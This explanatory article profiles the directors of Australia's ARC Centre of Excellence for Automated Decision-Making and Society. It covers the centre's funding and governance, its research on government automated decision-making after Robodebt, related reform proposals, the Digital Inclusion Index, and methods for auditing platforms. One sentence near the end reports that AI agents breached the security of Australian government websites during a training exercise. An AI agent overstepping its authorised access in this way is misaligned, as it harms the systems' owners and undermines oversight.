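# The Directors of Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society: Leadership, Research and Positions on AI Regulation

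## What the centre is and who leads it

The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) is an Australian research centre that studies how computer systems make decisions about people, and how to make those systems fairer and safer. RMIT University in Melbourne hosts it. Its director is Julian Thomas, of RMIT's School of Media and Communication, and its associate director is Jean Burgess, a professor of digital media at Queensland University of Technology (QUT). According to the *ADM+S Annual Report 2025*, the centre had 230 members at the end of 2025, including 95 students and 22 Chief Investigators, the senior researchers who lead the work.

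Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of computer systems to make, or help make, decisions about people. For example, when someone claims a government benefit online, a program may compare their answers with the eligibility rules, then either decide the claim itself or recommend a decision to an official, who signs it off. Both count as ADM, and neither needs artificial intelligence, since the program can follow a fixed list of rules. In a short public talk, *What is the ADM+S Centre?*, Thomas (2021) gave the examples of benefits, insurance, student grades and the choice of news items on social media, and spoke of computers "making or informing" key decisions. The Australian Research Council's *Social Sciences Week* profile of Thomas defines ADM more narrowly, as machines making decisions "without human involvement". Taken strictly, that would exclude cases where an official approves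 whatever the program recommends, so the broader wording is the better guide to what the centre studies.

### The grant and its end date

The Australian Research Council (ARC), a government body, funds the centre through a Centre of Excellence grant. These grants are large, fixed-term and competitive. The ARC pays one university to run a research program jointly with others, and the universities and outside partners contribute their own money and staff time. Dan Tehan, then education minister, announced the centre in October 2019, and the ARC approved A$31,783,576 for RMIT the following month (Australian Research Council, *Grant Award View*, 2019). UNSW Sydney (2019), one of the participating universities, put the total at A$71.1 million, of which A$39.3 million was to come from the universities and from partners such as Google Australia, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the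 Australian Red Cross and Volvo.

That larger figure includes contributions in kind as well as cash. In 2025 the universities and partners gave about A$1.8 million in cash and A$5.2 million in kind, mostly the working time of academics they already employed. The ARC supplied A$5.5 million, three-quarters of the year's cash income. Most of the centre's spending went on salaries.

The centre's funding ends in 2027, though some published accounts say 2026. Its seven-year grant was originally due to run from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2026, but the Australian Research Council later changed the term to 27 August 2020 to 26 August 2027. The centre formally began work on 28 August 2020.

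The ADM+S Centre's future after its ARC grant ends is much less settled. Its plan for 2026 gives priority to "legacy planning", meaning work to keep its research in use after the grant, but names no successor. Some parts of the centre will outlast it. The Australian Internet Observatory, a national facility for studying digital platforms that began as a centre initiative, has separate backing from the Australian Research Data Commons. Mapping the Digital Gap, a study of internet access and use in remote First Nations communities, has a second phase that runs to 2028. Centre staff also won A$30.6 million in additional research income between 2020 and 2025, nearly as much as the ARC grant. Individual projects can evidently find money elsewhere, but it is unclear whether anyone will fund the shared structure that connects them. The centre did, however, carry A$9.9 million forward at the end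 of 2025, more than it had spent that year.

### Who decides what

Thomas and Burgess co-chair the executive committee, which runs the centre day to day and oversees strategy, research projects, staffing, membership, budgets, outreach and training. Burgess also took over from Thomas as chair of the equity and diversity committee. Nick Walsh, the chief operating officer, sits on the executive committee and prepares the centre's consolidated accounts, which Thomas reviews. The staff who handle finance, communications, training and reporting work mainly from RMIT, with administrators at the partner universities.

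The committee had sixteen members in August 2026, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Executive Committee* page. Four of the seats belonged to representatives of early-career researchers and research students. Paul Henman of the University of Queensland, who led the centre's work on social services in November 2025, had a seat at the end of that year but not by the following August. Nicholas Carah, who leads the Queensland node, was on the committee instead. (A node is the part of the centre at one partner university.)

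The executive committee runs the centre, while the International Advisory Board offers strategic advice and an industry perspective on the research and helps the centre find contacts in business and policy. Deena Shiff chairs the board, and its other outside members are Peter Waters of the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Peter Mercieca of Cypher Advisory Group, Malavika Jayaram of Digital Asia Hub and Penny Harrison of the Australian Red Cross. Thomas, Burgess and Walsh also take part. The board met four times in 2025.

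Shiff said in April 2026 that research centres such as ADM+S "provide independent evidence" (ADM+S Centre, *ADM+S 2025 Annual Report highlights growing impact of AI and ADM research*, 2026). The centre's partnerships and funding bear on how independent it is. Some of its board members come from two partner organisations, Digital Asia Hub and the Red Cross, and its partners also include Google Australia and Telstra, which have an obvious interest in the subject. But all the partners together supplied only about 9% of the centre's cash income in 2025. The ARC has far more financial leverage. It requires annual reports and carried out a mid-term review. In 2026 the centre was still putting the review's recommendations into effect, with an emphasis on international impact.

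### Four programs and four focus areas

Thomas's case for a centre of this size rests on a claim about what an automated decision is. Biased data can lead a system to discriminate against people who are already at a disadvantage, and in his 2021 talk Thomas argued that technical repairs alone will not solve this, because the people and institutions around a system also shape what it does. The centre accordingly divides its research into four programs, and the benefit claim shows how they differ:

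- **Data** covers the information that goes in: where the records about the claimant come from, who collected them and who may share them.
- **Machines** covers the program that processes the claim, including whether it treats claimants fairly and can explain a refusal.
- **Institutions** covers the law, the agency's own rules, technical standards, and the courts or other bodies that settle disputes.
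- **People** covers those who design and operate the system as well as those who live with its decisions, and the inequalities between them.

Thomas sees the Institutions program as dealing with what makes the present wave of automation different from earlier ones. In his view, some of the newer systems are starting to take over the role of institutions, whereas industrial machinery took over human labour.

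Four focus areas cut across the programs and connect them to particular parts of Australian life. News and media covers search engines, personalised feeds, content moderation and online advertising. Social services covers systems that governments and charities use, often on people with little power to object. The health area examines automated diagnosis, monitoring and prediction, and the risk that they widen existing gaps in care. Mobilities began as transport and now includes energy and migration. The ADM+S Centre chose these fields because automated systems were already common in them and because they matched national research priorities. It also chose them because governments and communities have long pooled resources in these fields to protect people from serious harm, and an untested system may damage those protections.

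Most of the centre's work happens in large joint projects. It listed twelve at the end of 2025, including nine launched in 2024 and 2025 as its second phase. One examines how automation affects animals and ecosystems, from delivery drones to the control of feral cats. Its team includes Chief Investigators from the University of Melbourne, UNSW and Monash University, and is writing a guide for governments, companies and communities on handling environmental data.

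How closely the universities work together is harder to judge. The ADM+S Centre counted 63 cross-node publications in 2025, down from 93 the year before and short of its target of 110. It nevertheless reports that their share of all publications rose from 18% to 50%. The Centre got 50% by dividing the 63 by the number of journal articles, 125. The same report lists 211 publications for the year, which would make the share about 30%, a smaller increase.

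### The universities and their leading investigators

The centre set up nodes at nine universities in 2020, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Annual Reports* page, but by the end of 2025 it had eight, having lost Western Sydney University. RMIT University's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* page still refers to RMIT and eight others. The ADM+S Centre's *Chief Investigators* page of November 2025 lists only Heather Horst at Western Sydney, while the annual report for the same year places Horst at the University of Sydney. The node seems to have ended with Horst's move, though two associate investigators remained at Western Sydney. The ADM+S Centre's *Professional Staff* page of July 2026 is consistent with this, listing administrators at each of the seven other partner universities but none at Western Sydney.

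The leading investigators held the following roles on the two dates. The right-hand column lists only executive committee members, so anyone missing from it may still be at the centre.

| University | Roles in November 2025 | Executive committee roles in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RMIT (host) | Julian Thomas: director, lead of Institutions. Jason Potts: lead of Machines. Mark Sanderson: lead of Machines, co-lead of research training | Thomas: director, lead of Institutions |
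| QUT | Jean Burgess: associate director, lead of Data, co-lead of news and media. Daniel Angus: Chief Investigator, Data | Burgess: associate director, lead of Data and of news and media. Angus: lead of research infrastructure |
| Monash | Mark Andrejevic: lead of Data, co-lead of research training. Sarah Pink: co-lead of People and of mobilities | Andrejevic: lead of Data and of research training |
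| Swinburne | Anthony McCosker: lead of Data | McCosker: lead of Data |
| Melbourne | Christine Parker: Chief Investigator, Institutions | Parker: Chief Investigator, Institutions |
| Queensland | Paul Henman: lead of Machines and of social services | Nicholas Carah: node leader |
| Sydney | Kimberlee Weatherall: Chief Investigator, Institutions | Weatherall: Chief Investigator, Institutions. Heather Horst: lead of People and of research training |
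| UNSW | Deborah Lupton: lead of health, co-lead of People. Flora Salim: co-lead of Machines and of mobilities | Lupton: lead of health and of People. Salim: lead of mobilities |
| Western Sydney | Heather Horst: co-lead of People and of research training | None |

Several people share the same title, and three researchers at three universities led the Data program on both dates. No committee member is listed as lead of Machines or of social services in August 2026. Both may still have leads who are not on the committee, as Potts and Sanderson led Machines in 2025 without seats on it.

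When UNSW Sydney announced its part in the centre in 2019, it said Lupton would run the university's node and lead the People program and the health area. She still held leading roles in both the program and the health area in 2026. The 2019 announcement also named Leanne Dowse as co-lead for social services, but she appears in neither of the later lists.

### Why media scholars run it

Both directors come from the study of media rather than law or computer science, and their careers partly explain why the centre focuses so much on news, advertising and access to technology. The centre also studies welfare claims and medical diagnosis, and it has plenty of technical expertise. Salim, for example, is a professor of computer science, and Nickels (2026), in *Professor Flora Salim named Fellow of the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences*, reported her election to that academy in October.

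Thomas trained as a historian at the Australian National University. In the early 2000s he worked on ARC projects about media regulation, studying how old policy aims, such as making telephone and television services available to as many people as possible, could survive a change of technology. He directed the Swinburne Institute for Social Research from 2005 to 2016 and then RMIT's Social Change research platform, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Prof Julian Thomas* profile. Since 2015 he has also led the team that produces the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, which measures how well Australians can access, afford and use digital services.

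He told the Australian Research Council that he approaches automation through media because new technologies are often used intensively in media and communications before they reach the rest of the economy, so media offer an early view of wider changes. This is a good reason to start with media, but findings about a news feed may not apply to a welfare decision, where a mistake can cost someone their income and the law sets out how officials must decide. The centre has to address these differences through its focus areas outside media.

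Burgess was deputy director of an earlier ARC Centre of Excellence, on creative industries and innovation, from 2011 to 2014, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Jean Burgess* profile. She was then founding director of QUT's Digital Media Research Centre until 2020. In August 2020 she took up her current post and became convenor of the QUT node, according to QUT's *Distinguished Professor Jean Burgess* page. She researches the social effects of digital platforms and AI, and new methods for studying them. She has directed the QUT GenAI Lab since 2024. QUT has since announced her election as president of the Australian Academy of the Humanities. Thomas was elected to the academy's council in 2017.

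## Automated decisions in government: the centre's studies and the proposed federal law

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used a computer program to demand repayment of welfare benefits, often from people who owed nothing. According to *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, by the independent federal MP Kate Chaney (2026), it ran from 2016 to 2019 and covered more than 400,000 people, many on low incomes. The scheme was unlawful and used no artificial intelligence. Both facts are relevant to what the centre's researchers have since asked governments to do.

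### How Robodebt created false debts

An unemployed person's benefit in Australia depends on what they earn each fortnight, but the scheme used tax records that showed only annual income. The program divided the annual figure by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. If this was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the program flagged the difference as a possible overpayment.

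Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits, earning nothing. They earn A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. They correctly reported no earnings while on benefits, but the program assigns them A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a simplified rule), the program calculates an overpayment of A$500 a fortnight and a total debt of A$6,500, when the person owes nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady pay, and people who move on and off benefits are among the least likely to have it.

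Chaney writes that the program often ran without human oversight or reliable evidence from the people concerned, and that it caused financial hardship and mental distress and in some cases was linked to suicide. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for ADM in its services (recommendation 17.1) and that a body monitor such systems (17.2). According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted both recommendations but had implemented neither by September 2026.

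Smaller failures have continued. The MP Helen Haines told Parliament in August 2025 that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had found 964 unlawful terminations of jobseekers' payments between April 2022 and July 2024 (Australia Institute 2025).

### Counting the systems in New South Wales

Robodebt became notorious because it hurt so many people, but most automated systems get far less scrutiny. In 2023 the centre mapped the systems that state agencies and local councils in New South Wales used, with support from the NSW Ombudsman's office. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, is the first of the study's eight listed authors, and Paul Henman is the second.

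The team surveyed public servants, asking them to report, categorise and briefly describe their systems. It also searched the published material of every state department, agency and council, and interviewed public servants for a few case studies. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) summarised the survey results in *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry*, a submission to the federal Parliament:

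| | State departments and agencies | Local councils |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to the survey | 77 | 35 |
| Used or planned to use ADM | 60% | 40% |
| Systems reported | 136 | 77 |

The most common type was the structured decision-making tool, which gathers and filters information and guides an official through a decision. Many were programs that apply fixed rules automatically. Others used AI, and several councils had cameras or sensors, for instance to read licence plates. No rural council reported a specific system. Agencies and councils mostly used ADM to deliver services and deal with the public, to check whether people follow rules or help them do so, and to allocate resources.

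So officials still seemed to be making most of the final decisions, but the researchers found many systems that could technically run without an official. Their hypothetical example was AI that detects drivers holding phones or not wearing seat belts. An official has typically checked the result. As accuracy improves, an agency could drop that check without buying a new system, and politicians or even senior public servants might not notice.

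The totals include systems that agencies were still developing, testing or planning, as well as those in use. They also depend on what agencies knew about their own systems, and it was not always clear who within a department was responsible for a system or knew about it. Most of the more than 120 councils in New South Wales did not respond, so the 40% figure may not hold for them. By comparison, the UK's National Audit Office got a 98% response rate when it surveyed 87 government bodies about AI in 2023.

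Systems are also hard to count. *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Weatherall, Angus et al., 2024), to which Thomas and Burgess both contributed, noted that it is hard to identify where an ADM system begins and ends. A single benefit claim might pass through an online form, an identity check, a risk score and a payment program, which one agency could report as four systems and another as one. The study is therefore better evidence that ADM is widespread than of exactly how many systems there are.

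An earlier centre review by Lyndal Sleep, Brooke Coco and Henman produced rather different results. They searched public information about Australian social services in 2021 and 2022 and identified 29 systems, most of which used machine learning. The method may explain part of the difference, since public information probably over-represents newer and more striking technology. Nineteen of the systems involved self-service, which makes people responsible for entering their own data and keeping track of the system, a particular burden for those with poor internet access or a disability.

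### What the centre asked Parliament for

Weatherall led the October 2024 submission, which nine researchers wrote for the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit. The researchers, who did not include Thomas or Burgess, cautioned that not everyone at the centre would agree with every point.

They argued that Parliament should govern what agencies do, whatever technology they use. For many years the government has scored jobseekers on their risk of long-term unemployment. The original tool used ordinary statistics, and the authors understood that its replacement used machine learning, but both are equally opaque to the jobseeker. The authors also noted that courts tend to review individual, final decisions, while agencies increasingly automate earlier steps, such as sorting people into categories or choosing whom to investigate.

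Outside suppliers can make it even harder to find out how an automated decision was made. In a 2022 tribunal case, an applicant, O'Brien, asked a New South Wales department how it calculated rental subsidies. The calculation ran on servers belonging to a private company, Northgate. Because the department still formally made the decision, the law did not treat the work as contracted out. If it had, the department's contract would have had to give it an immediate right to the relevant information.

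The federal government had a binding AI policy for its agencies by then, but Weatherall and colleagues called it "extraordinarily limited". Agencies had to appoint accountable officials and publish a statement about their approach to AI. They also had to consider finding out where they were using AI, but were not required to do so. Canada required structured risk assessments, and the United States kept a mandatory federal inventory that listed 710 uses of AI.

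The researchers asked for binding rules across the public sector and a coordinating body with the power to impose and monitor them. They also wanted the government to clarify how the law applies to automated decisions and to pay more attention to disability access, environmental costs and people affected by trauma. For the binding rules, they supported the mandatory guardrails that the government was then proposing for high-risk AI. That support is somewhat at odds with their argument, because rules limited to AI would not have covered Robodebt.

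The committee reported in February 2025 and cited the submission repeatedly, according to Campbell (2025), in *ADM+S Submission cited in new Parliament report*. It made four recommendations:

- The public service should ask its staff about AI in their annual census.
- The government should convene a working group within 12 months to develop frameworks for managing bias and risks to national sovereignty.
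- Parliament should have a permanent joint committee on AI, established by statute.
- Government guidance should clearly define the AI systems it covers.

None of these would have created the coordinating body or forced an agency to test a system or explain a decision. The last also keeps attention on defining AI, although the committee had noted the researchers' view that automation can affect people's rights with or without AI. Parliament has gone some way towards the third. It appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). But select committees are temporary, and this one was created by a resolution rather than a statute.

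### The case for automation

Governments automate mainly for speed and consistency. A program can calculate and pay a Medicare rebate as soon as someone has seen a doctor, and it applies the same rule to everyone. Officials then have more time for cases that need judgement. Chaney agrees and adds that automation can reduce human error and save taxpayers money.

Some people also think that machines are easier to correct than officials. Professor Anton van den Hengel told a Senate inquiry into AI that a machine will answer truthfully if asked how biased it is. Monash University, one of the centre's partners, told the inquiry that bias in AI is easier to identify and quicker to fix. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of the inquiry's report, contrasts these claims with the centre's reply that controlling bias in a system's output has "not yet proven effective" and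 that even the largest technology companies struggle with it.

Robodebt lends some support to both sides. A test on one person with uneven earnings would have exposed its error, whereas testing a whole department of officials for prejudice would be much harder. Yet the scheme ran for years. A system that is easy to test is safer only if someone tests it and has the authority to stop it. Consistency can also spread a mistake. Robodebt applied the same bad formula to hundreds of thousands of people, far more than the one person harmed when an official misreads a payslip.

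The centre's researchers do not oppose automation. In the October 2024 submission, they wrote that government should show how technology can improve access and public services. They were more sceptical about some promised savings. A UK government study had estimated that AI could bring productivity gains in the billions and that machines could do close to a third of civil service tasks, but the researchers noted that it had not properly considered the costs. They also thought machine learning, which works on patterns and probabilities, was less suitable for applying clear legal rules. An ordinary program can apply such rules, provided the rules are right.

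### The Attorney-General's framework

The centre made its most direct request to the Attorney-General's Department, which consulted on a federal ADM framework between November 2024 and January 2025. Thomas, the centre's director, was one of seven people who signed its submission, along with Weatherall and Henman. According to ADM+S's *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025), they wanted the framework to cover all technical systems and to require checks before agencies use a system, active monitoring afterwards, and an independent body to enforce standards across government. They also wanted agencies to secure transparency when buying systems, which would help with cases like O'Brien's.

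Other respondents wanted some of the same things. The Attorney-General's Department received 41 submissions, and its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* lists checks before use, continuing oversight, human intervention and rights of review among the main themes.

On 20 July 2026, six ministers and assistant ministers said in a joint media release, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, that the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, would lead work on a framework to "better regulate" ADM in federal agencies. The wording covers ADM in general, with AI as one example, so its scope matches what the centre had requested. The ministers did not say whether the framework would be a law, who would enforce it or when it would start.

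Henry Fraser, a legal researcher at QUT who had contributed to the centre's May 2024 submission, welcomed the renewed interest but described most of the priorities as old policies that the government had put off for months or years (Fraser, 2026, *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*). The Royal Commission had recommended the ADM framework, for example, three years earlier.

Some narrower rules have progressed. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts federal legislation, now expects new provisions on automated decisions to include transparency requirements and safeguards. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require organisations to disclose certain uses of ADM in their privacy policies. Weatherall and colleagues doubted that such general information would help anyone understand a particular decision.

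Meanwhile, the government has been extending automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. In June 2026, a commentary from UTS (2026), a Sydney university, warned that an NDIS bill would remove the regular internal review of automated decisions and instead let the agency's head step in when they saw fit. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that Parliament passed the bill in August.

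### Chaney's bill

On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney MP introduced a separate proposal, a private member's bill called the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. One reason for it was an aged-care tool that determined older people's support packages. For most of a year, officials could not override its results even when they thought they were wrong. According to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it took a Senate revolt to win an override, which applies only to "clearly incorrect" cases.

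The bill would cover significant automated actions by federal bodies. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists its main provisions. Agencies would have to assess risks before automating and explain automated decisions to the people affected. A human would have to be able to override high-risk systems. In general, agencies could not automate discretionary judgements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would have review and audit powers, and a public register would list the systems. At least 23 agencies use automated decision-making but only four say so on their websites, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

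This is close to what the centre wanted in early 2025 and far more specific than the government's announcement. The main difference is that the summary mentions no rules for buying automated systems. The centre's influence on the bill seems to have been indirect. Chaney's policy paper cites the centre's research as evidence that some agencies are not following the federal AI policy, but there is no sign that the centre made a submission on the bill.

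The bill might not have stopped Robodebt. Its limit on automating discretionary judgements would not have helped the worker with the false A$6,500 debt, because dividing a number by 26 involves no discretion. A ban on unlawful automation would have added little by itself, since the scheme was already unlawful. A risk assessment might have caught the error, but only if the agency had tested the formula on people with irregular earnings and taken the result seriously.

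The duty to explain would probably have helped more. If the government had told the worker that it was assuming an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, they could have seen the mistake at once. An official with the power to override the decision could then have cancelled the debt, provided they were free to reject averaging itself, since re-entering the same figures would have produced the same A$6,500. As of October 2024, according to Weatherall and colleagues, the federal benefits agency was still sending debt notices that did not explain the calculation. An earlier bill from the MP Andrew Wilkie took a simpler approach and would have required human oversight of any debt above A$2,000 before the debt took effect.

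Explanations and overrides mostly correct one debt at a time, often only after someone complains. Ending the whole Robodebt scheme required someone to examine the method behind all the debts, and the Ombudsman's audits would be most useful for that. The Royal Commission found that some officials tried to mislead the Ombudsman during Robodebt. Parliament has since strengthened the office's powers, as InnovationAus' *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat* reported. Public servants now have a legal duty to assist its investigators. An audit would therefore be more likely to expose a similar scheme today, though much would depend on whether the Ombudsman had the staff to carry it out.

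The bill may not get that far. OPAX lists no progress since the day Chaney introduced it. Of the five other Chaney bills on the site, four have dropped off the parliamentary agenda and one is still pending.

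## The directors' own research on digital inclusion and generative AI

Thomas mainly measures who can get online in Australia, while Burgess mainly studies the platforms people use online. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request) now matters to both. Their research is also relevant to automated government. *Measuring Australia's Digital Divide* (Thomas, McCosker and colleagues, 2025) found that 92.1% of Australians use government services online, so someone who struggles with a website or runs out of data may be unable to claim a benefit or dispute a debt.

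### How the Digital Inclusion Index works

The Australian Digital Inclusion Index, which Thomas's team produces, scores the country from 0 to 100. The national score in the 2025 edition is 73.6. The underlying survey runs every two years, most recently in 2024. The 2024 responses came from 3,065 people in the general survey, 807 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in remote communities, and another 1,998 who mostly live in cities and regional areas.

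The researchers weight the answers to match the Australian population and score three dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | National score |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Connections, devices and how often people go online | 76.8 |
| Affordability | Whether a household can pay for a good connection | 70.3 |
| Digital Ability | Skills, knowledge and confidence | 73.6 |

Each dimension counts equally, so the overall score is simply their average.

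Affordability takes the most work to calculate. The team prices unlimited home broadband plus a mobile plan with at least 61 gigabytes a month for each household member aged 13 or over. This costs about A$161 a month for someone living alone and A$1,227 for a household of eleven or more. The team subtracts the cost from the household's income and converts the remainder into a score.

This method makes the score depend heavily on income. Someone living alone on A$3,000 a month has A$2,839 left after the internet bill, while someone on A$10,000 has A$9,839. Halving the price of broadband would barely change the difference between them. A low Affordability score can therefore reflect low income rather than expensive internet. The bill matters much more in large, poor households, where a good connection for everyone can take up to a quarter of the income.

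Digital Ability is based on people's own reports, such as whether they know how to check if information is trustworthy. It rose by 8.7 points between the 2023 and 2025 editions, and from 23.3 to 41.5 among people aged 75 and over. Thomas and colleagues think new internet users and training programs probably explain the rise among older people. Some of that rise could also come from confidence growing faster than skill, which would be hard to detect with this kind of survey.

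### Who is left out

The researchers class 20.6% of Australians as digitally excluded, but the reasons vary. Public housing residents score 13.2 points below the national average, mostly because of cost. They are 26.0 points behind on Affordability and 9.3 on Access, which implies a gap of only about 4 points on Digital Ability. People aged 75 and over are 32.1 points behind on Digital Ability. Cheaper broadband, which the team wants governments to support for people on low incomes, would help public housing residents more than pensioners who are afraid of scams.

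Australian governments have promised equal levels of digital inclusion for First Nations people by 2026. In the 2024 survey, First Nations people still scored 10.5 points lower than other Australians. The ADM+S Centre reported a gap of 7.5 points in 2023, but the gap has not necessarily widened, because the team has since changed how it measures affordability and surveyed many more First Nations people outside remote areas. The gap in remote areas fell from 21.6 points to 15.5, and in very remote areas from 23.5 to 19.7, although the new affordability measure affects those comparisons too.

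The remote figures come from Mapping the Digital Gap, which the centre and Telstra set up in 2021. APO, an online library of policy research, describes it as the first comprehensive study of its kind. The researchers work with local organisations and surveyed ten communities between 2022 and 2024, according to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's page *Australian Digital Inclusion Index (ADII)*. They also publish reports on individual places, such as a 2026 update on Galiwin'ku in the Northern Territory. In 2024 the federal government announced a A$68 million package to narrow the digital gap, including A$6 million for the Index team to collect more First Nations data.

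The Australian Bureau of Statistics uses the Index to track how ready the country is for digital change, as part of the Treasury's wellbeing framework, and the Productivity Commission uses it to monitor the First Nations target. The bureau's *Digital preparedness* page, dated September 2025, stops at the 2022 score of 73.2. That score is not comparable with the latest score of 73.6, because the new Affordability scores are not comparable with the old ones. The small difference between the two overall scores also hides substantial rises in Access and Digital Ability.

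Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, is the Index's long-standing partner, and two of the 2025 edition's ten authors work there. The company stands to gain if governments subsidise broadband for people who cannot afford it. Still, the results do not make the industry look good. One in twenty Australians often or always cuts back on essentials such as food to pay for internet access, and among one-parent families the figure is 13.4%.

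### Who uses generative AI

The team added questions about generative AI to the 2024 survey. *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows* (Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues, 2025), which Thomas co-wrote, drew on answers from more than 5,500 adults. It reported that 45.6% had recently used a generative AI tool, compared with 39% in another Australian study that year. The higher figure is a little surprising because Thomas's team included people who do not use the internet, which should have lowered the result. The two studies may have asked the question differently.

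Groups with high rates of digital exclusion tended to use AI less:

| Group | Digitally excluded | Recently used generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| All Australians | 20.6% | 45.6% |
| First Nations people | 40.9% | 36.6% |
| People who did not complete secondary school | 54.5% | 20.6% |
| People aged 75 and over | 66.5% | 10.6% |

Use also varied widely by work and study. Students had the highest rate, at 78.9%, and professionals were more than twice as likely as labourers to use the tools (67.9% against 31.8%). People who speak a language other than English at home were more likely to have used generative AI than those who speak only English (58.8% against 41.4%), which runs against the usual pattern of digital disadvantage. Thomas and colleagues suggest that translation may be part of the reason.

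Among users, 82.6% generated text, 41.5% images and 19.9% computer code. Only 8.6% used a chatbot for conversation or social connection, but the figure was 19% in remote areas and 7.7% in metropolitan ones. In the Index report, 13.7% of Australians paid for premium tools, while Hegarty and colleagues give the figure as 13.6% of users. The second is more plausible, since the first would mean that about three in ten users had a subscription in 2024.

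Hegarty and colleagues call these differences an "AI divide" and worry that it will deepen existing inequalities. People with weaker digital skills may miss the benefits of AI and be easier to fool with deepfakes and AI-powered scams. Even someone who has never used a chatbot can get a scam call from a cloned voice.

The argument about missed benefits is less well supported, because a usage rate does not separate people who cannot use a tool from those who tried it and decided against it, or those whose jobs give them little reason to use it. A labourer who does not use ChatGPT at work has not obviously lost anything. The 2024 figures are also almost certainly too low for late 2026, so they are now mainly useful as a baseline.

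### The 2023 report to government

Thomas and Burgess had advised the government on generative AI before any of this data existed. In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, the National Science and Technology Council, which advises the federal government, commissioned a rapid report on the technology. The council wanted to know what opportunities and risks it would bring over two, five and ten years, and how other advanced economies were responding. Thomas and Burgess were lead authors with Genevieve Bell and Shazia Sadiq. *Generative AI* came out that June and drew on 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers.

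The opportunities included analysing medical images, improving engineering designs, and forecasting and managing natural emergencies. But the authors were concerned that a few large, mostly American companies controlled the technology, and that Australia had little capacity to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

The worry about concentration has held up well. Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, which Thomas and colleagues gave as examples in 2025, all belong to large American companies. Opportunities such as optimising a bridge look less typical of later use. In the 2024 survey, people mostly used generative AI to write text and to find information for work or study.

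Bell and colleagues based their assessment on how people were using the technology at the time, while warning that it was changing quickly. That was sensible for a report written in a hurry, but in early 2023 people had little experience of AI agents, which can browse websites and complete tasks without a person checking each step. Within about three years, the report's ten-year questions about chatbots had become questions about agents. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the security of Australian government websites during a training exercise, as Rob Nicholls and Jeannie Marie Paterson recounted in an article in the ADM+S Centre's *Automation and the future of human and planetary health* (2026).

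The government cited the report in January 2024, in its interim response to a consultation on safe and responsible AI. According to Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*, the citation appeared in a discussion of AI's opportunities. The government also drew on a separate centre submission, led by Weatherall, for a diagram of the harms that can occur at each stage of an AI system's life. Campbell wrote that the centre had wanted its contributions to prompt government action on risks, but the government seems to have found the directors' own report more useful as a source of good news about AI.

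### How to study a platform from outside

Surveys can establish who uses a platform, but feeds and advertising differ between users, and people often cannot say why they saw a particular post or advertisement or what others saw instead. In an October 2026 article that the ADM+S Centre republished, Daniel Angus and Timothy Graham of QUT wrote that platform companies can observe how their systems treat millions of people, while researchers and regulators see only fragments.

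Data donation is one way around this. Volunteers agree to share records of what a platform shows them, and researchers combine the records. Burgess and her colleagues used the method in the Australian Ad Observatory, which examined advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a web browser extension and gave basic details such as their age and gender. When they scrolled through Facebook on a computer, the extension sent the researchers copies of posts marked as advertising. The team could then search the collection by advertiser or topic and compare what different groups had seen. Roughly 2,000 people took part and together recorded several hundred thousand advertisements.

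Suppose a gambling company shows an advertisement only to young men for two days. A regulator outside that group would probably never see it, but one volunteer in the group is enough to preserve a copy. The method is therefore good for proving that an advertisement ran and that at least some people saw it.

It is much weaker at showing how common something is. People who install research software are unlikely to be typical, so if 5% of the advertisements in the collection promoted gambling, the figure for all Australians could be quite different. An advertisement missing from the collection may still have run. A desktop browser extension also records nothing on a phone, so it could leave out people who have only a mobile connection. Thomas's research puts them at 9.7% of Australians and 18.8% of public housing residents. Some of the people whom a predatory loan advertisement could harm most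 would be among the hardest to include.

The Australian Internet Observatory turns this kind of work into a shared national service, so other researchers can use its tools instead of building their own. It also extends data donation to phones, which solves the technical problem with mobile advertising, but donation still depends on volunteers.

Data donation also makes it difficult to determine why people see different content. If young men in the collection saw more gambling advertisements than older women, their age or sex might explain it, but so might an interest in football. Angus and Graham describe another method, the "sock puppet" audit, that can separate these explanations. Researchers create identical fictitious accounts, change one characteristic and compare what the platform shows them. These accounts are less realistic because no actual person is behind them. Platforms can also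 ban them, and platforms' terms of service have led to lawsuits. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data about hateful posts, but X lost. The two methods work best together, because researchers can find a pattern in donated records and then use fictitious accounts to test what causes it.

### The current generative AI projects

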